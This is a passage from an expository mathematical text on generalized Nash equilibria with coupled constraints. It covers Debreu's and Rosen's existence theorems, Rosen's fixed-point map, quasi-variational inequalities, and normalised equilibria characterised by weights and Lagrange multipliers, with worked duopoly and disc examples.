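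A closed graph prevents options from disappearing in the limit, and lower semicontinuity prevents new ones from appearing there. Dutang (2013), in *Existence Theorems for Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems*, illustrates these two continuity conditions with two correspondences on the real line. The first is {0} everywhere except at 0, where it is [−1, 1], and it has a closed graph but is not lower semicontinuous. The second is [−1, 1] everywhere except at 0, where it is {0}, and it is lower semicontinuous but does not have a closed graph.

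Either kind of jump can leave a game without an equilibrium. In the earlier example of a channel that only one user can use at a time, suppose that only player 1 has to respect the limit. Player 1 can choose any x between 0 and 1 if player 2 chooses y = 0, but must otherwise choose x = 0. Player 2 can choose any y between 0 and 1, whatever player 1 does. Player 1 wants x to be as large as possible, and player 2 wants y to equal x. If y is positive, player 1 must choose x = 0, and player 2 then prefers y = 0. If y is 0, player 1 chooses x = 1, and player 2 then prefers y = 1. The game therefore has no equilibrium, although it satisfies every hypothesis of the lemma except lower semicontinuity. If player 2 had to respect the limit too, (1, 0) would be an equilibrium.

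For the other kind of jump, suppose player 1 can choose any x when y is positive but only x = 0 when y is 0. Player 1 wants x to be 1, and player 2 wants y to equal 1 − x. If y is positive, player 1 chooses 1, so player 2 prefers 0. If y is 0, player 1 must choose 0, so player 2 prefers 1. So there is no equilibrium, and the only condition that fails is the closed graph.

Debreu's 1952 theorem replaces convexity with a weaker condition, contractibility. A set is contractible if it is non-empty and can shrink continuously to a point within itself. Convex sets and star shapes are contractible, but a circle is not. Dutang restates the theorem as follows.

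**Debreu's theorem.** An equilibrium exists if, for every player i:

- K_i is a contractible polyhedron. A polyhedron here is a set that one can continuously deform, without tearing or gluing, into a finite union of convex hulls of finitely many points.
- A_i has a closed graph.
- u_i is continuous on that graph.
- The best value φ_i(x_-i), which is the largest payoff player i can get from A_i(x_-i), is continuous in x_-i.
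- The set of best responses to each x_-i is contractible.

These conditions give B a closed graph. Suppose that x^k converges to x and that best responses y_i^k to x_-i^k converge to y_i. Because A_i has a closed graph, y_i is available at x_-i. The payoff from y_i is the limit of the best values φ_i(x_-i^k), which is φ_i(x_-i) by continuity, so y_i is a best response. Begle's fixed-point theorem, which allows contractible values where Kakutani's requires convex ones, then gives an equilibrium.

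The hypotheses of the lemma imply those of the theorem. Every non-empty compact convex set is a contractible polyhedron, and quasi-concavity makes the best-response sets convex. φ_i is continuous by Berge's maximum theorem, whose proof uses both continuity conditions. Lower semicontinuity keeps the best value from jumping up in the limit, because strategies close to the best one in the limit were already available just before it. The closed graph and compactness keep it from jumping down, because the limit of good strategies is still available.

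The table shows how each result deals with the difficulties.

| Difficulty | Arrow–Debreu lemma | Debreu's theorem |
|---|---|---|
| B can leave R | The fixed-point argument uses the product of the sets K_i | Same |
| Sections can be empty | A_i(x_-i) is non-empty for every x_-i | Every set of best responses is contractible, and so non-empty |
| Sections can change abruptly | Closed graph and lower semicontinuity | Closed graph and a continuous best value |
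| Best responses can form separate pieces | Convex sections and quasi-concave payoffs | Contractible sets of best responses |

Debreu's condition on the best value allows a section to jump if the jump does not affect that value. In the disc example with u_1 = z, the best value is h, which is discontinuous at (1, 0). But if player 1 wants the lowest height, so that u_1 = −z, the best value is 0 everywhere. Debreu's theorem then applies for any continuous payoff of player 2 that is concave in player 2's own choice. The Arrow–Debreu lemma does not apply, because the section still jumps.

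Neither result applies directly to the three firms on the cube of all outputs between 0 and 1, because some sections there are empty. The map F, which only needs sections at points of R, still gives an equilibrium. Blagojević and Schütte weaken the convexity conditions further with a theorem from algebraic topology.

### How Arrow and Debreu satisfied the hypotheses in a market

In the game that Arrow and Debreu used to model a competitive economy, consumers choose what to consume, firms choose production plans, and a fictitious player chooses non-negative prices that add up to 1. This player's goal is to maximise the value of excess demand, so it has a reason to raise the prices of goods in short supply. Only the consumers have options that depend on the others' choices, because each must stay within a budget.

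A consumer's budget set could be empty, because consumers receive shares of the firms' profits, and for arbitrary prices and production plans those profits could be large losses. Arrow and Debreu therefore counted a consumer's total profit income as zero whenever it was negative. This makes no difference at an equilibrium, since a firm can always avoid a loss by producing nothing.

A budget set can also jump when a price reaches zero. Suppose a consumer owns one loaf of bread and no wine, and could eat up to ten loaves. At any positive price of bread, the consumer can afford at most one loaf. If bread is free, the consumer can take ten. The option of ten loaves appears only at a price of zero, so the budget set is not lower semicontinuous there.

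To exclude such cases, Arrow and Debreu assumed that every consumer could live on strictly less of each good than they own. In the bread example, the consumer would then also own some wine, which would pay for ten loaves once bread was cheap enough. More generally, the consumer's income exceeds the cost of some possible bundle. That bundle stays affordable when prices change slightly. If the change makes a bundle that uses up the whole income unaffordable, mixing in a little of the cheaper bundle makes it affordable again. The amount needed shrinks to zero with the price change, so the mixtures converge to the original bundle.

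Arrow and Debreu called this assumption "clearly unrealistic". Their second theorem replaces it with the weaker assumption that each person can supply some type of productive labour, but adds other assumptions about production and demand.

The sets of conceivable plans were not compact either. Arrow and Debreu showed that the plans consistent with the economy's total resources are bounded, and enclosed those plans in a large cube. An equilibrium of the game restricted to the cube is also an equilibrium of the original game, because if someone preferred a plan outside the cube, a small step towards it would stay inside the cube and be an improvement.

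Knowing only that an equilibrium exists may not be very informative. In *Rethinking Arrow--Debreu* (2025), consumers choose both their own prices and their trades, and the equilibria are again the fixed points of a best-response correspondence. At every set of prices, there is an equilibrium in which nobody trades.

### Quasi-variational inequalities

If the payoffs are differentiable, a condition on their slopes can replace the comparison of payoffs. Let g(x) be the pseudogradient, the vector that stacks each player's payoff gradient with respect to their own strategy. Suppose that every section is convex and every payoff is concave in the player's own strategy. Then x_i is a best choice exactly when no move within the section has a positive slope at x_i. Adding these conditions over the players, we find that x is an equilibrium exactly when x is in P(x) and

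g(x)·(y − x) ≤ 0 for every y in P(x).

The dot denotes the inner product. Since P(x) is a product, we can recover the separate conditions from the sum by changing one player's strategy at a time. The summed condition is a quasi-variational inequality because y ranges over a set P(x) that depends on x, rather than over a fixed set as in an ordinary variational inequality. The two problems coincide when P(x) does not depend on x (Kapron and Samieefar, 2024, *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory*).

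In the two-player example, g(x) = (2(1 − x1), 1 − 2x2). At an equilibrium x = (α, 1 − α), both components of g(x) are nonnegative, and P(x) is the rectangle [0, α] × [0, 1 − α]. No point in P(x) has a larger coordinate than x does, so the inequality holds. At x = (0.3, 0.7), g(x) is (1.4, −0.4). Taking y = (0.3, 0.5) gives g(x)·(y − x) = 0.08 > 0, so x is not an equilibrium.

This equivalence requires concavity. Dutang states an existence theorem based on quasi-variational inequalities without assuming concavity, but that version is false. In one counterexample, two players choose numbers x1 and x2 between −1 and 1, with payoffs u_1 = (x1 − x2)² and u_2 = −(x1 − x2)². Player 1 wants to be as far from player 2 as possible, while player 2 wants to match player 1, so there is no equilibrium. But g is zero wherever x1 = x2, so all these points solve the inequality.

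According to Pang and Fukushima (2005), Bensoussan recognised the connection between these games and quasi-variational inequalities as early as 1974, in work on quadratic problems in infinite-dimensional spaces. In *Generalized Nash games and quasi-variational inequalities*, Harker (1991) used the theory of these inequalities to study the games' qualitative and quantitative properties, and proved that, under certain conditions, a solution of a suitable ordinary variational inequality also solves the quasi-variational one. Kulkarni and Shanbhag, in *Revisiting Generalized Nash Games and Variational Inequalities*, consider this result particularly important because ordinary variational inequalities are generally easier to handle.

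The reformulation alone does not remove the problem of abrupt sections. The solutions are the fixed points of the correspondence that sends x to the points y of P(x) that maximize g(x)·y. These points are the best responses when each payoff is replaced with its linear approximation at x. In the disc example, player 1's payoff is already linear, so this correspondence jumps at (1, 0), as B does.

When all the players share one convex set R, an ordinary variational inequality avoids the jump. Suppose that x is in R and that g(x)·(y − x) ≤ 0 for every y in R. For any y in P(x), the move from x to y is the sum of the players' separate moves:

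y − x = the sum over players of (y_i, x_-i) − x.

Each profile (y_i, x_-i) is in R, so the inner product of each term with g(x) is at most zero, and so is the inner product of their sum with g(x). The point x therefore solves the quasi-variational inequality and is an equilibrium. The converse can fail, because R may contain profiles outside P(x), and the ordinary inequality must hold for those profiles too.

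## Rosen's existence theorem, step by step

Rosen avoided the changing sections by adding up the payoffs and then maximising the sum over all of R, a set that stays the same whatever the players do.

**Rosen's theorem.** Let R be a non-empty, compact, convex joint feasible set. Suppose that every payoff u_i is continuous in the whole profile and concave in player i's own strategy. Then the game has an equilibrium.

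The theorem has no condition on how the sections of R vary. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (2025) describes this as a trade in which Rosen's result drops Debreu's assumption on the sets of feasible responses but relies on the joint set being convex. The payoffs must also satisfy the theorem's conditions at some profiles outside R, for a reason given in the proof.

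### Rosen's map

For each x in R, let

Γ(x) = all y in R that maximise ρ(x,y) over R,

where ρ(x,y) is the payoff sum. Imagine a planner who proposes one profile y for everybody and scores it by adding up what each player would get by moving alone from x_i to y_i. The planner may propose only feasible profiles, so Γ(x) always lies inside R, whereas best responses can leave it.

In the two-player example on the triangle x1 + x2 ≤ 1, the payoff sum is

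ρ(x,y) = −(y1 − 1)² − (y2 − 1/2)².

It does not depend on x, because neither player's payoff depends on the other's number. Both players would hit their targets at (1, 1/2), and the sum is largest at the point of the triangle closest to (1, 1/2), which is (3/4, 1/4). Γ therefore sends every x to (3/4, 1/4), its only fixed point. This point is one of the equilibria found earlier, and the others are not fixed points of Γ.

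Γ(x) usually does depend on x. Take the duopoly again, with profits q_i(1 − q1 − q2), and add a shared cap on total output, q1 + q2 ≤ 1/2. Then

ρ(x,y) = y1(1 − y1 − x2) + y2(1 − y2 − x1).

Without the cap, the best choices would be y1 = (1 − x2)/2 and y2 = (1 − x1)/2. They add up to at least 3/4 when x respects the cap, so the maximum over R must lie on the edge y1 + y2 = 1/2. It is at the point where a little more output would add equally to either firm's term, which means 1 − x2 − 2y1 = 1 − x1 − 2y2. Solving the two equations gives

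y1 = 1/4 + (x1 − x2)/4 and y2 = 1/4 − (x1 − x2)/4.

Γ therefore sets total output equal to the cap and halves the difference between the firms' outputs. It sends (1/2, 0) to (3/8, 1/8), and (3/8, 1/8) to (5/16, 3/16). The only fixed point is (1/4, 1/4), where each firm would like to produce 3/8 but the cap prevents it. The best-response map, by contrast, sends (0, 0) to (1/2, 1/2), where total output is twice the cap.

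### The proof

The proof checks the conditions of Kakutani's theorem for Γ on the set R, and then shows that a fixed point is an equilibrium.

1. **Γ(x) is non-empty.** For a fixed x, the sum ρ(x,y) is continuous in y. A continuous function reaches its maximum on the non-empty compact set R.

2. **Γ(x) is convex.** For a fixed x, each term u_i(y_i, x_-i) is concave in y_i, so the sum is concave in y. If y and z both maximise it, any weighted average of them is in R, since R is convex, and gives a sum at least as large. The average is therefore a maximiser too.

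3. **Γ has a closed graph.** Suppose that x^k converges to x, that y^k converges to y, and that y^k is in Γ(x^k) for every k. Take any z in R. Then ρ(x^k, y^k) ≥ ρ(x^k, z) for every k, and by continuity ρ(x,y) ≥ ρ(x,z). Since R is closed, y is in R, so y is in Γ(x).

4. **Γ has a fixed point.** Kakutani's theorem gives an x* in R that belongs to Γ(x*). In other words, ρ(x*,x*) ≥ ρ(x*,y) for every y in R.

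5. **The fixed point is an equilibrium.** Suppose some player i could gain by moving alone from x*_i to a strategy z_i in their section at x*. The profile y = (z_i, x*_-i) is then in R. Every other player's term in ρ(x*,y) is the same as in ρ(x*,x*), and player i's term is larger. So ρ(x*,y) > ρ(x*,x*), which contradicts step 4.

Kapron and Samieefar restate the proof in an appendix, but they go straight from the continuity of ρ to Kakutani's theorem and leave step 3 to the reader. That step shows the advantage of Rosen's approach. The alternative z comes from R, which is the same set for every k, so the proof does not need the continuity of the sections that the best-response argument required. Kapron and Samieefar remark that these continuity conditions are often too strong for the games one wants to study.

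In the disc example, where player 1's section jumps from {0} to [0, 1] at one point of the rim, Γ is constant. Player 1 maximises the height z and player 2 maximises b, so the planner maximises z + b over the tilted cone. The maximum is 1, attained at the points (z, 1 − z, z) with z between 0 and 1. These points are all fixed points, and they are the game's only equilibria.

Step 5 uses neither convexity nor continuity. A fixed point x* of Γ is an equilibrium for any joint feasible set R and any payoffs defined wherever ρ uses them. The argument changes only one player's strategy in x*, and a change within that player's section keeps the profile in R.

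### What each hypothesis does

The hypotheses on R and on the payoffs matter even in games without a shared constraint. In each game below, only the hypothesis in the first column fails, and there is no equilibrium.

| Hypothesis | Where the proof uses it | A game without it |
|---|---|---|
| R is bounded | Step 1 | One player names any real number and wants it to be as large as possible |
| R is closed | Steps 1 and 3 | One player chooses x with 0 ≤ x < 1 and wants it to be as large as possible |
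| R is convex | Steps 2 and 4 | Two players each choose 0 or 1; player 1 wants to match player 2, who wants to differ |
| Payoffs are continuous | Steps 1 and 3 | One player chooses x in [0, 1] and gets x if x < 1, but 0 if x = 1 |
| Payoffs are concave in the player's own strategy | Step 2 | The earlier game on [−1, 1] in which player 1 wants to be far from player 2, who wants to match player 1 |

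In the third game, the payoffs can be u_1 = −(x1 − x2)² and u_2 = −(x1 + x2 − 1)². Both are continuous, and each is concave in that player's own number. If the players can choose any number from 0 to 1, R becomes the whole unit square and (1/2, 1/2) is an equilibrium.

*A note on coupled constraint Nash games* points out that each player's payoff must be continuous in the other players' strategies as well as in the player's own. Suppose two players choose numbers in [0, 1]. Player 1 gets x1 if x2 is below 1 and −x1 if x2 equals 1, while player 2 wants to match player 1. If x2 is below 1, player 1 chooses 1, and player 2 then wants 1 as well. If x2 is 1, player 1 chooses 0, and player 2 then wants 0. So no equilibrium exists, although each payoff is continuous and concave in the player's own number.

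The Arrow–Debreu lemma requires only quasi-concave payoffs, but Rosen's proof requires concave ones, because a sum of quasi-concave functions need not be quasi-concave. For example, let two players on the triangle x1 + x2 ≤ 1 have payoffs x1² and x2². Each payoff increases with the player's own number, so it is quasi-concave. But the sum y1² + y2² is largest only at (1, 0) and (0, 1), so Γ(x) consists of these two points and Kakutani's theorem does not apply.

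### Payoffs at profiles outside R

We compute ρ(x,y) for x and y in R, but its terms are payoffs at the profiles (y_i, x_-i), which can be infeasible. In the two-player example, let x = (0, 1) and y = (1, 0). Player 1's term is the payoff at (y1, x2) = (1, 1), which violates the limit x1 + x2 ≤ 1. The proof therefore assumes that player 1's payoff is defined at (1, 1), even though the players can never reach that profile.

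More precisely, u_i must be defined at every (y_i, x_-i) with x and y in R, and it must be continuous there and concave in y_i. With two players, these profiles make up all of K_1 × K_2, where K_i is the set of strategies that player i uses somewhere in R. With more players, they may make up only part of the product of the K_i. For the three firms that share a line of capacity 1, ρ uses the profile (1, 1/2, 1/2), since the second and third firms can send 1/2 each while the first is idle. It never uses (1, 1, 1), because no feasible profile has two firms each sending 1.

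The condition is easy to miss because it usually appears in the description of the game, not in the theorem. Calderón and Cotrina, like *A note on coupled constraint Nash games*, give each player a loss at every point of the space, feasible or not. Kapron and Samieefar assume that payoffs are continuous on the full product of the players' strategy sets. But Blagojević and Schütte define each payoff only where the player's constraint allows the move, which is enough for best responses but not for Γ.

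A payoff formula that works on R may fail at points outside R where ρ evaluates it. Suppose two users send jobs to a server at rates x1 and x2 with x1 + x2 ≤ 0.9, and each user's payoff includes the negative of the average delay, 1/(1 − x1 − x2). The formula gives a negative delay at (0.9, 0.9), which ρ uses, and is undefined where x1 + x2 = 1. We can fix this by replacing the delay term with its tangent line at x1 + x2 = 0.9 whenever the total exceeds 0.9. The term there becomes −10 − 100(x1 + x2 − 0.9), which keeps the payoff continuous and concave. The equilibria do not change, because the definition of equilibrium compares only feasible profiles.

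Such a repair is not always possible. *Equilibrium non-existence in generalized games* (Tóbiás, 2022) presents a game with a shared convex constraint that satisfies the usual convexity, compactness, continuity and concavity assumptions but has no equilibrium. The example is consistent with Rosen's theorem because it concerns a different model, in which players need not have preferences over infeasible profiles. Banks and Duggan (2001), in *Existence of Nash Equilibria on Convex Sets*, prove existence in that model by assuming instead that the sections are lower semicontinuous, so that no new options appear suddenly in the limit. Tóbiás shows that their theorem fails without that assumption. By Rosen's theorem, the payoffs in such a game have no extension beyond R that meets his conditions.

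Here is another game of this kind. Player 1 chooses a height z, player 2 chooses a point (a, b), and R consists of the profiles with

0 ≤ z ≤ 1, 0 ≤ b ≤ 1 and a² ≤ (1 − z)b.

R is compact. It is also convex, because the last condition says that |a| is at most the square root of (1 − z)b, which is a concave function of z and b. If b is positive, player 1 can choose any height from 0 up to

h = 1 − a²/b.

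If player 2 chooses (0, 0), player 1 can choose any height up to 1. At every other point on the curve b = a², the only height available is 0, so the section jumps at (0, 0).

Player 2 wants to be at the point (√(z(1 − z)), z), which is always available, and loses the square of the distance from it. Player 1's payoff is z times a factor g, where

g = (h − 2b)/(h + 2b) if b > 0, and g = 1 at (0, 0).

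For fixed (a, b), this payoff is linear in z and therefore concave. It is also continuous on R, which needs checking only at profiles with (a, b) = (0, 0). If (a, b) approaches (0, 0) while z approaches a positive height, h cannot approach 0 because h ≥ z, so b/h approaches 0 and g approaches 1. If z approaches 0 instead, the payoff approaches 0 because g lies between −1 and 1.

There is no equilibrium:

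- If z = 0, player 2 chooses (0, 0). Player 1's payoff there is z, so player 1 wants to move up to 1.
- If z > 0, player 2 chooses the point with b = z, where h is also z. The factor g is then −z/(3z) = −1/3, so player 1 wants to move down to 0.

Player 1's payoff can't be extended beyond R so that it is both continuous and concave in player 1's height. At the point player 2 chooses for a small positive z, player 1 gets 0 at height 0 and −z/3 at height z. If the extended payoff is concave, player 1 gets at most −1/3 at height 1. As z shrinks, player 2's point approaches (0, 0), where player 1 gets 1 at height 1, so the extended payoff would have to jump.

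Existence thus requires either well-behaved payoffs outside R or some control over the sections. When the sections are lower semicontinuous, payoffs on R are enough, because the map F from the previous section, which moves only part of the way towards the best responses, never uses payoffs at infeasible profiles. The sections are lower semicontinuous for every R with finitely many flat faces, including the triangle.

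Giving every player a payoff of minus infinity outside R does not help. The sum ρ(x,y) would then be minus infinity whenever any player's separate move from x to y is infeasible. The planner would therefore have to choose y from the product of the sections at x, so the feasible set would again change with x.

Payoffs outside R cannot affect which profiles are equilibria, but they can affect which equilibria are fixed points of Γ. In the two-player example, suppose that player 1 gets no benefit from exceeding the limit, so the payoff at an infeasible (x1, x2) equals the payoff at (1 − x2, x2). This payoff is still continuous and concave in x1, and it is unchanged inside the triangle. Now consider an equilibrium (α, 1 − α) and let the planner shift a small amount along the edge.

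- Shifting towards player 1 adds nothing to player 1's term, because player 2's old choice leaves no room. It cannot add to player 2's term either, since player 2 has no more than the target of 1/2.
- Shifting towards player 2 costs player 1's term 2(1 − α) per unit and adds 2α − 1 to player 2's. This raises the sum only if α is above 3/4.

The fixed points of Γ are now all the equilibria with α between 1/2 and 3/4. With the original payoffs, shifting towards player 1 would add 2(1 − α) per unit to the sum and subtract 2α − 1. This would increase the sum for every α below 3/4, so only α = 3/4 would remain a fixed point.

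### The same fixed point from the Nikaido–Isoda lemma

The lemma of Nikaidô and Isoda gives the point x* in step 4 without Kakutani's theorem. With S = R and ρ the payoff sum, Rosen's hypotheses ensure the continuity and concavity that the lemma requires, so R contains a point x* with ρ(x*,x*) ≥ ρ(x*,y) for every y in R. This is the condition for x* to belong to Γ(x*), so x* is an equilibrium by step 5.

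The lemma already covers coupled sets, although Marchi applies it only to games in which each player has a fixed set of strategies. A shared constraint requires only one short extra step, showing that the maximum over a coupled R still rules out a gain from any feasible move by a single player. Calderón and Cotrina combine the Nikaido–Isoda function with Fan's minimax theorem in the same way, as part of a proof for unbounded sets.

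### Reducing Rosen's game to a classical one

Calderón and Cotrina show that Rosen's theorem follows from Arrow and Debreu's. The lemma does not apply directly to games like the disc example, so they replace the original n players with two new ones who face no shared constraint.

Each new player chooses an entire profile from R. The first chooses x and the second chooses y, and any x in R can go with any y in R. Their paper uses losses, but in terms of payoffs the game is as follows:

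- The first player receives −‖x − y‖, the negative of the distance between the two profiles.
- The second player receives ρ(x,y), the payoff sum of the original game.

The first player can always copy the second, so its only best choice is x = y. The second player's best choices are the profiles in Γ(x). Therefore, at an equilibrium of the new game, both players choose the same profile x*, and x* belongs to Γ(x*). By step 5, x* is an equilibrium of the original game.

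The new game has an equilibrium by the classical existence theorem for product sets, which Calderón and Cotrina credit to Debreu, Glicksberg and Fan. The theorem applies because both players choose from the non-empty, compact, convex set R, and their payoffs are continuous, with the negative distance concave in x and ρ concave in y. The classical theorem is the special case of the Arrow–Debreu lemma in which no player's options depend on the others' choices, so Rosen's theorem follows from that lemma.

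In the duopoly with a cap of 1/2 on total output, suppose the first player chooses (1/2, 0). The second player's best reply is (3/8, 1/8), and the first player then wants to copy it. The only outcome that neither player wants to change is the one where both choose (1/4, 1/4). The two original firms' limits on each other remain only as the requirement that the second player choose both outputs together from R.

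The reduction shows that Rosen's theorem follows from the classical existence theorem. Work that Calderón and Cotrina cite already implied this. Yu and colleagues had derived Kakutani's theorem from the classical theorem by turning a fixed-point problem into a game, and Rosen's theorem follows from Kakutani's. The reduction makes the connection direct by using a game that has two players regardless of how many the original game had.

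The translation does not weaken Rosen's hypotheses or find more equilibria. The second player's payoff is still ρ, so the original payoffs must have suitable values outside R. The example with no equilibrium shows that we cannot simply drop this requirement. An equilibrium of the original game that is not a fixed point of Γ has no counterpart in the new game. Concavity also matters, because if the payoffs are only quasi-concave, the second player's best choices may not form a convex set. Calderón and Cotrina note that existence still follows from the classical theorem in that case, but through a longer argument that uses a variational inequality and a three-player game.

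## Which equilibria Rosen's map finds and which it misses

On a product set, the fixed points of Γ are exactly the equilibria. On a coupled set, every fixed point is still an equilibrium, by the last step of Rosen's proof, but an equilibrium need not be a fixed point. In the two-player example with x1 + x2 ≤ 1, the equilibria are the points (α, 1 − α) with 1/2 ≤ α ≤ 1, but the only fixed point of Γ is (3/4, 1/4). In the duopoly with a cap of 1/2 on total output, every division of the cap is an equilibrium, since neither firm wants to produce less and the cap prevents either from producing more, but only the equal division is a fixed point of Γ.

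### Why the converse fails

At the equilibrium (1/2, 1/2) of the two-player example, player 2 is at its target, and player 1 would like to choose a larger value but the joint constraint prevents it. Rosen's map misses this equilibrium because it maximizes the sum of the payoffs from the players' separate moves, which sends (1/2, 1/2) to (3/4, 1/4). Player 1's term rises from −1/4 to −1/16 and player 2's falls from 0 to −1/16, so the sum rises by 1/8. Player 1 cannot move to 3/4 alone, because (3/4, 1/2) is infeasible, and player 2 has no reason to lower its own choice first.

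A profile x is an equilibrium if and only if ρ(x,x) ≥ ρ(x,y) for every y in P(x), the product of the sections at x. It is a fixed point if and only if the inequality holds for every y in R. P(x) and R are the same if R is a product, but if R is coupled, each may contain profiles that the other lacks.

Profiles in P(x) but outside R make no difference. Over P(x) the sum splits by player, so if some y in P(x) raises it, some player can raise it by moving alone, and that move stays in R. Rosen's map misses an equilibrium x when a profile y in R but outside P(x) raises the sum. For at least one player i, (y_i, x_-i) is then infeasible, so the sum includes a payoff that player i could not get by moving alone. Changing the payoffs outside R can therefore change the fixed points without changing the equilibria.

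Under Rosen's hypotheses, Γ can miss an equilibrium only on the boundary of R. At an interior equilibrium, every player can take a small step in any direction, and none of these steps raises that player's payoff. Because each payoff is concave in the player's own strategy, that strategy is then the best overall, even counting infeasible ones. No y in R can therefore raise any term of the sum, so the equilibrium is a fixed point of Γ.

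Calderón and Cotrina give an example, taken from earlier work, in which the planner's choice is extreme. Two players choose non-negative numbers x1 and x2 with 2x1 + x2 ≤ 1, and each wants their own number to be 2. Every point on the edge 2x1 + x2 = 1 is an equilibrium. The planner picks the point of R closest to (2, 2), which is (0, 1). Player 1 gets nothing because their number uses up the limit twice as fast as player 2's.

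### The gap over R

For x in R, the gap W(x), in which y ranges over P(x), is zero exactly when x is an equilibrium. The maximum of Ψ(x,y) over y in R, written V(x), is zero exactly when x is a fixed point of Γ, and it can differ from W(x) on a coupled set. Blagojević and Schütte prove that if V(x) = 0, then x is an equilibrium, and note that the converse fails in general. They first show that V(x) = 0 implies W(x) = 0, but the single-move argument in Rosen's proof gives the result directly, because it shows that no player can gain more than V(x) by moving alone.

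In the example, the gap over R at an equilibrium is

V(α, 1 − α) = 2(α − 3/4)².

V is 0 at (3/4, 1/4) and 1/8 at the two ends of the segment, while W is 0 along the whole segment. So a profile with positive V can still be an equilibrium. But if V(x) = ε, no player can gain more than ε by moving alone.

Neither gap is always larger than the other. At (1/2, 1/4), V is 3/16 and W is 1/4, because W adds the gains from two moves that would leave R if made together. V has the advantage that y ranges over the same set for every x, but a method that searches for zeros of V can find only the fixed points of Γ.

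### Weights

The planner does not have to count all players equally. Let r = (r_1, ..., r_n) be positive weights, and let Γ_r(x) be the set of all y in R that maximise

r_1u_1(y_1, x_-1) + ... + r_nu_n(y_n, x_-n).

Multiplying a payoff by a positive number preserves its continuity and concavity and the player's preferences. Rosen's proof therefore shows that Γ_r has a fixed point for every choice of positive weights r, and this point is an equilibrium of the original game. It is called a normalised equilibrium for the weights r, or also a variational equilibrium if the weights are equal. If the payoffs are differentiable, the weighted pseudogradient g(x,r) is the gradient of the weighted sum in y at y = x, so x is a fixed point of Γ_r exactly when it satisfies the variational inequality g(x,r)·(y − x) ≤ 0 for every y in R, which gives the variational equilibrium its name.

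In the two-player example, the planner maximises

−r_1(y1 − 1)² − r_2(y2 − 1/2)².

The maximum lies on the sloping edge, at a point (1 − s, s). Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives r_1s = r_2(1/2 − s), and so

s = r_2 / (2(r_1 + r_2)).

Equal weights give s = 1/4, as before. Weights (3, 1) give (7/8, 1/8), and weights (1, 3) give (5/8, 3/8). As the ratio of the weights varies, s takes every value strictly between 0 and 1/2. Positive weights therefore give every equilibrium except the endpoints (1/2, 1/2) and (1, 0).

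We could try to reach the endpoints by giving one player a weight of zero. With weights (1, 0), the only fixed point is (1, 0). But with weights (0, 1), the planner cares only that y2 = 1/2, so every point (x1, 1/2) with 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1/2 is a fixed point. Only (1/2, 1/2) is an equilibrium, since at the others player 1 would raise x1 to 1/2. The proof that fixed points are equilibria fails here because a gain for player 1 no longer raises the weighted sum.

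On a product set, positive weights do not change which equilibria are variational. Bongarti and Hintermüller (2025), in *Structure versus regularity of set-valued maps in convex generalized Nash equilibrium problems*, write that on any other set they do. This is true only if the shared constraint binds at some equilibrium. If the duopoly's cap on total output is 1 instead of 1/2, R is a triangle, not a product set, but the only equilibrium is (1/3, 1/3), the same as without a cap, so it is the fixed point for all positive weights.

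They also restate a result of Rosen's about raising one player's weight, under a condition that gives each set of weights a single normalised equilibrium. If the equilibrium changes, that player's strategy shifts in a direction in which the player's payoff is still increasing at the new equilibrium. For example, when r_1 rises from 1 to 3, x1 rises from 3/4 to 7/8, and player 1 would still gain from a higher x1. The player may not end up better off, though, since the others' strategies may change too.

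### The multiplier condition

We can also use multipliers to tell which equilibria are normalised. Suppose R is the set of profiles with h_k(x) ≤ b_k for k = 1, ..., m, where each h_k is convex and differentiable, and the payoffs are differentiable. Player i's multiplier λ_ik is the rate at which player i's best payoff would rise if the limit b_k were raised slightly for that player while the other players' strategies stayed fixed.

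If x is an equilibrium, each player solves a constrained maximisation problem. Under mild conditions on the constraints, the player's best choice satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions:

∇_iu_i(x) = λ_i1∇_ih_1(x) + ... + λ_im∇_ih_m(x),

where ∇_i is the gradient with respect to player i's own strategy, no multiplier is negative, and λ_ik is 0 if constraint k has slack. In words, the constraints exactly offset whatever the player would still gain by moving. Limits on one player's own strategy, such as x_i ≥ 0, have multipliers of their own, which need not be related across players.

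At a fixed point of Γ_r, the planner solves a single problem, so each constraint has a single multiplier Λ_k:

r_i∇_iu_i(x) = Λ_1∇_ih_1(x) + ... + Λ_m∇_ih_m(x) for every player i.

Dividing by r_i gives the players' own conditions with λ_ik = Λ_k/r_i. For every shared constraint k, therefore,

r_1λ_1k = r_2λ_2k = ... = r_nλ_nk.

Conversely, if the players' multipliers at an equilibrium x satisfy this condition, setting Λ_k to the common value recovers the planner's conditions. Because the payoffs are concave and R is convex, those conditions are enough for x to maximise the weighted sum, so the equilibrium is normalised for r. Shikhman (2022), in *On Local Uniqueness of Normalized Nash Equilibria*, defines a normalised equilibrium by the equality.

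In the two-player example, loosening the shared constraint at (α, 1 − α) would raise player 1's payoff at the rate 2(1 − α) and player 2's at the rate 2α − 1. These rates are the players' multipliers, and they are equal only at α = 3/4, where both are 1/2.

| Weights | Normalised equilibrium | Multipliers | Weight times multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | (5/8, 3/8) | 3/4 and 1/4 | 3/4 for both |
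| (1, 1) | (3/4, 1/4) | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 for both |
| (3, 1) | (7/8, 1/8) | 1/4 and 3/4 | 3/4 for both |

A player with a larger weight has a smaller multiplier at the equilibrium, because the planner has given that player more room.

The condition also explains why Rosen's map misses the endpoints. At (1/2, 1/2), the multipliers are 1 and 0, and no positive weights make r_1·1 equal to r_2·0. At (1, 0), player 1's multiplier is 0 and player 2's is positive, so no positive weights work there either. With only one shared constraint, the main obstacle is that one player's multiplier is zero while another's is positive. *The Limits of "Fairness" of the Variational Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Hall, Dörfler and colleagues, 2025) cites a result that every equilibrium is normalised for some weights if all the players' multipliers are positive whenever the constraint has no slack. The proof sets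 r_i = 1/λ_i.

Another obstacle is that a player may have no finite multiplier. Suppose two players each choose one coordinate of a point in the disc x1² + x2² ≤ 1, and each wants their own coordinate to be as large as possible. The equilibria are the points on the rim where neither coordinate is negative. At (0, 1), player 1 cannot raise x1 above 0. If the limit rose from 1 to 1 + δ, player 1 could move to √δ. The gain per unit of increase in the limit is 1/√δ, which grows without bound as δ approaches 0, so player 1 has no finite multiplier. When the weights are positive, the planner maximises r_1y1 + r_2y2 at a point where both coordinates are positive, and so never chooses (0, 1). Shikhman gives an example of each obstacle and notes that both persist under small changes to the payoffs and constraints.

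### Several shared constraints

In these examples with one constraint, the missed equilibria are endpoints, which the normalised equilibria approach as the weights become more unequal. With several constraints, Γ_r can miss most of the equilibria for every choice of weights.

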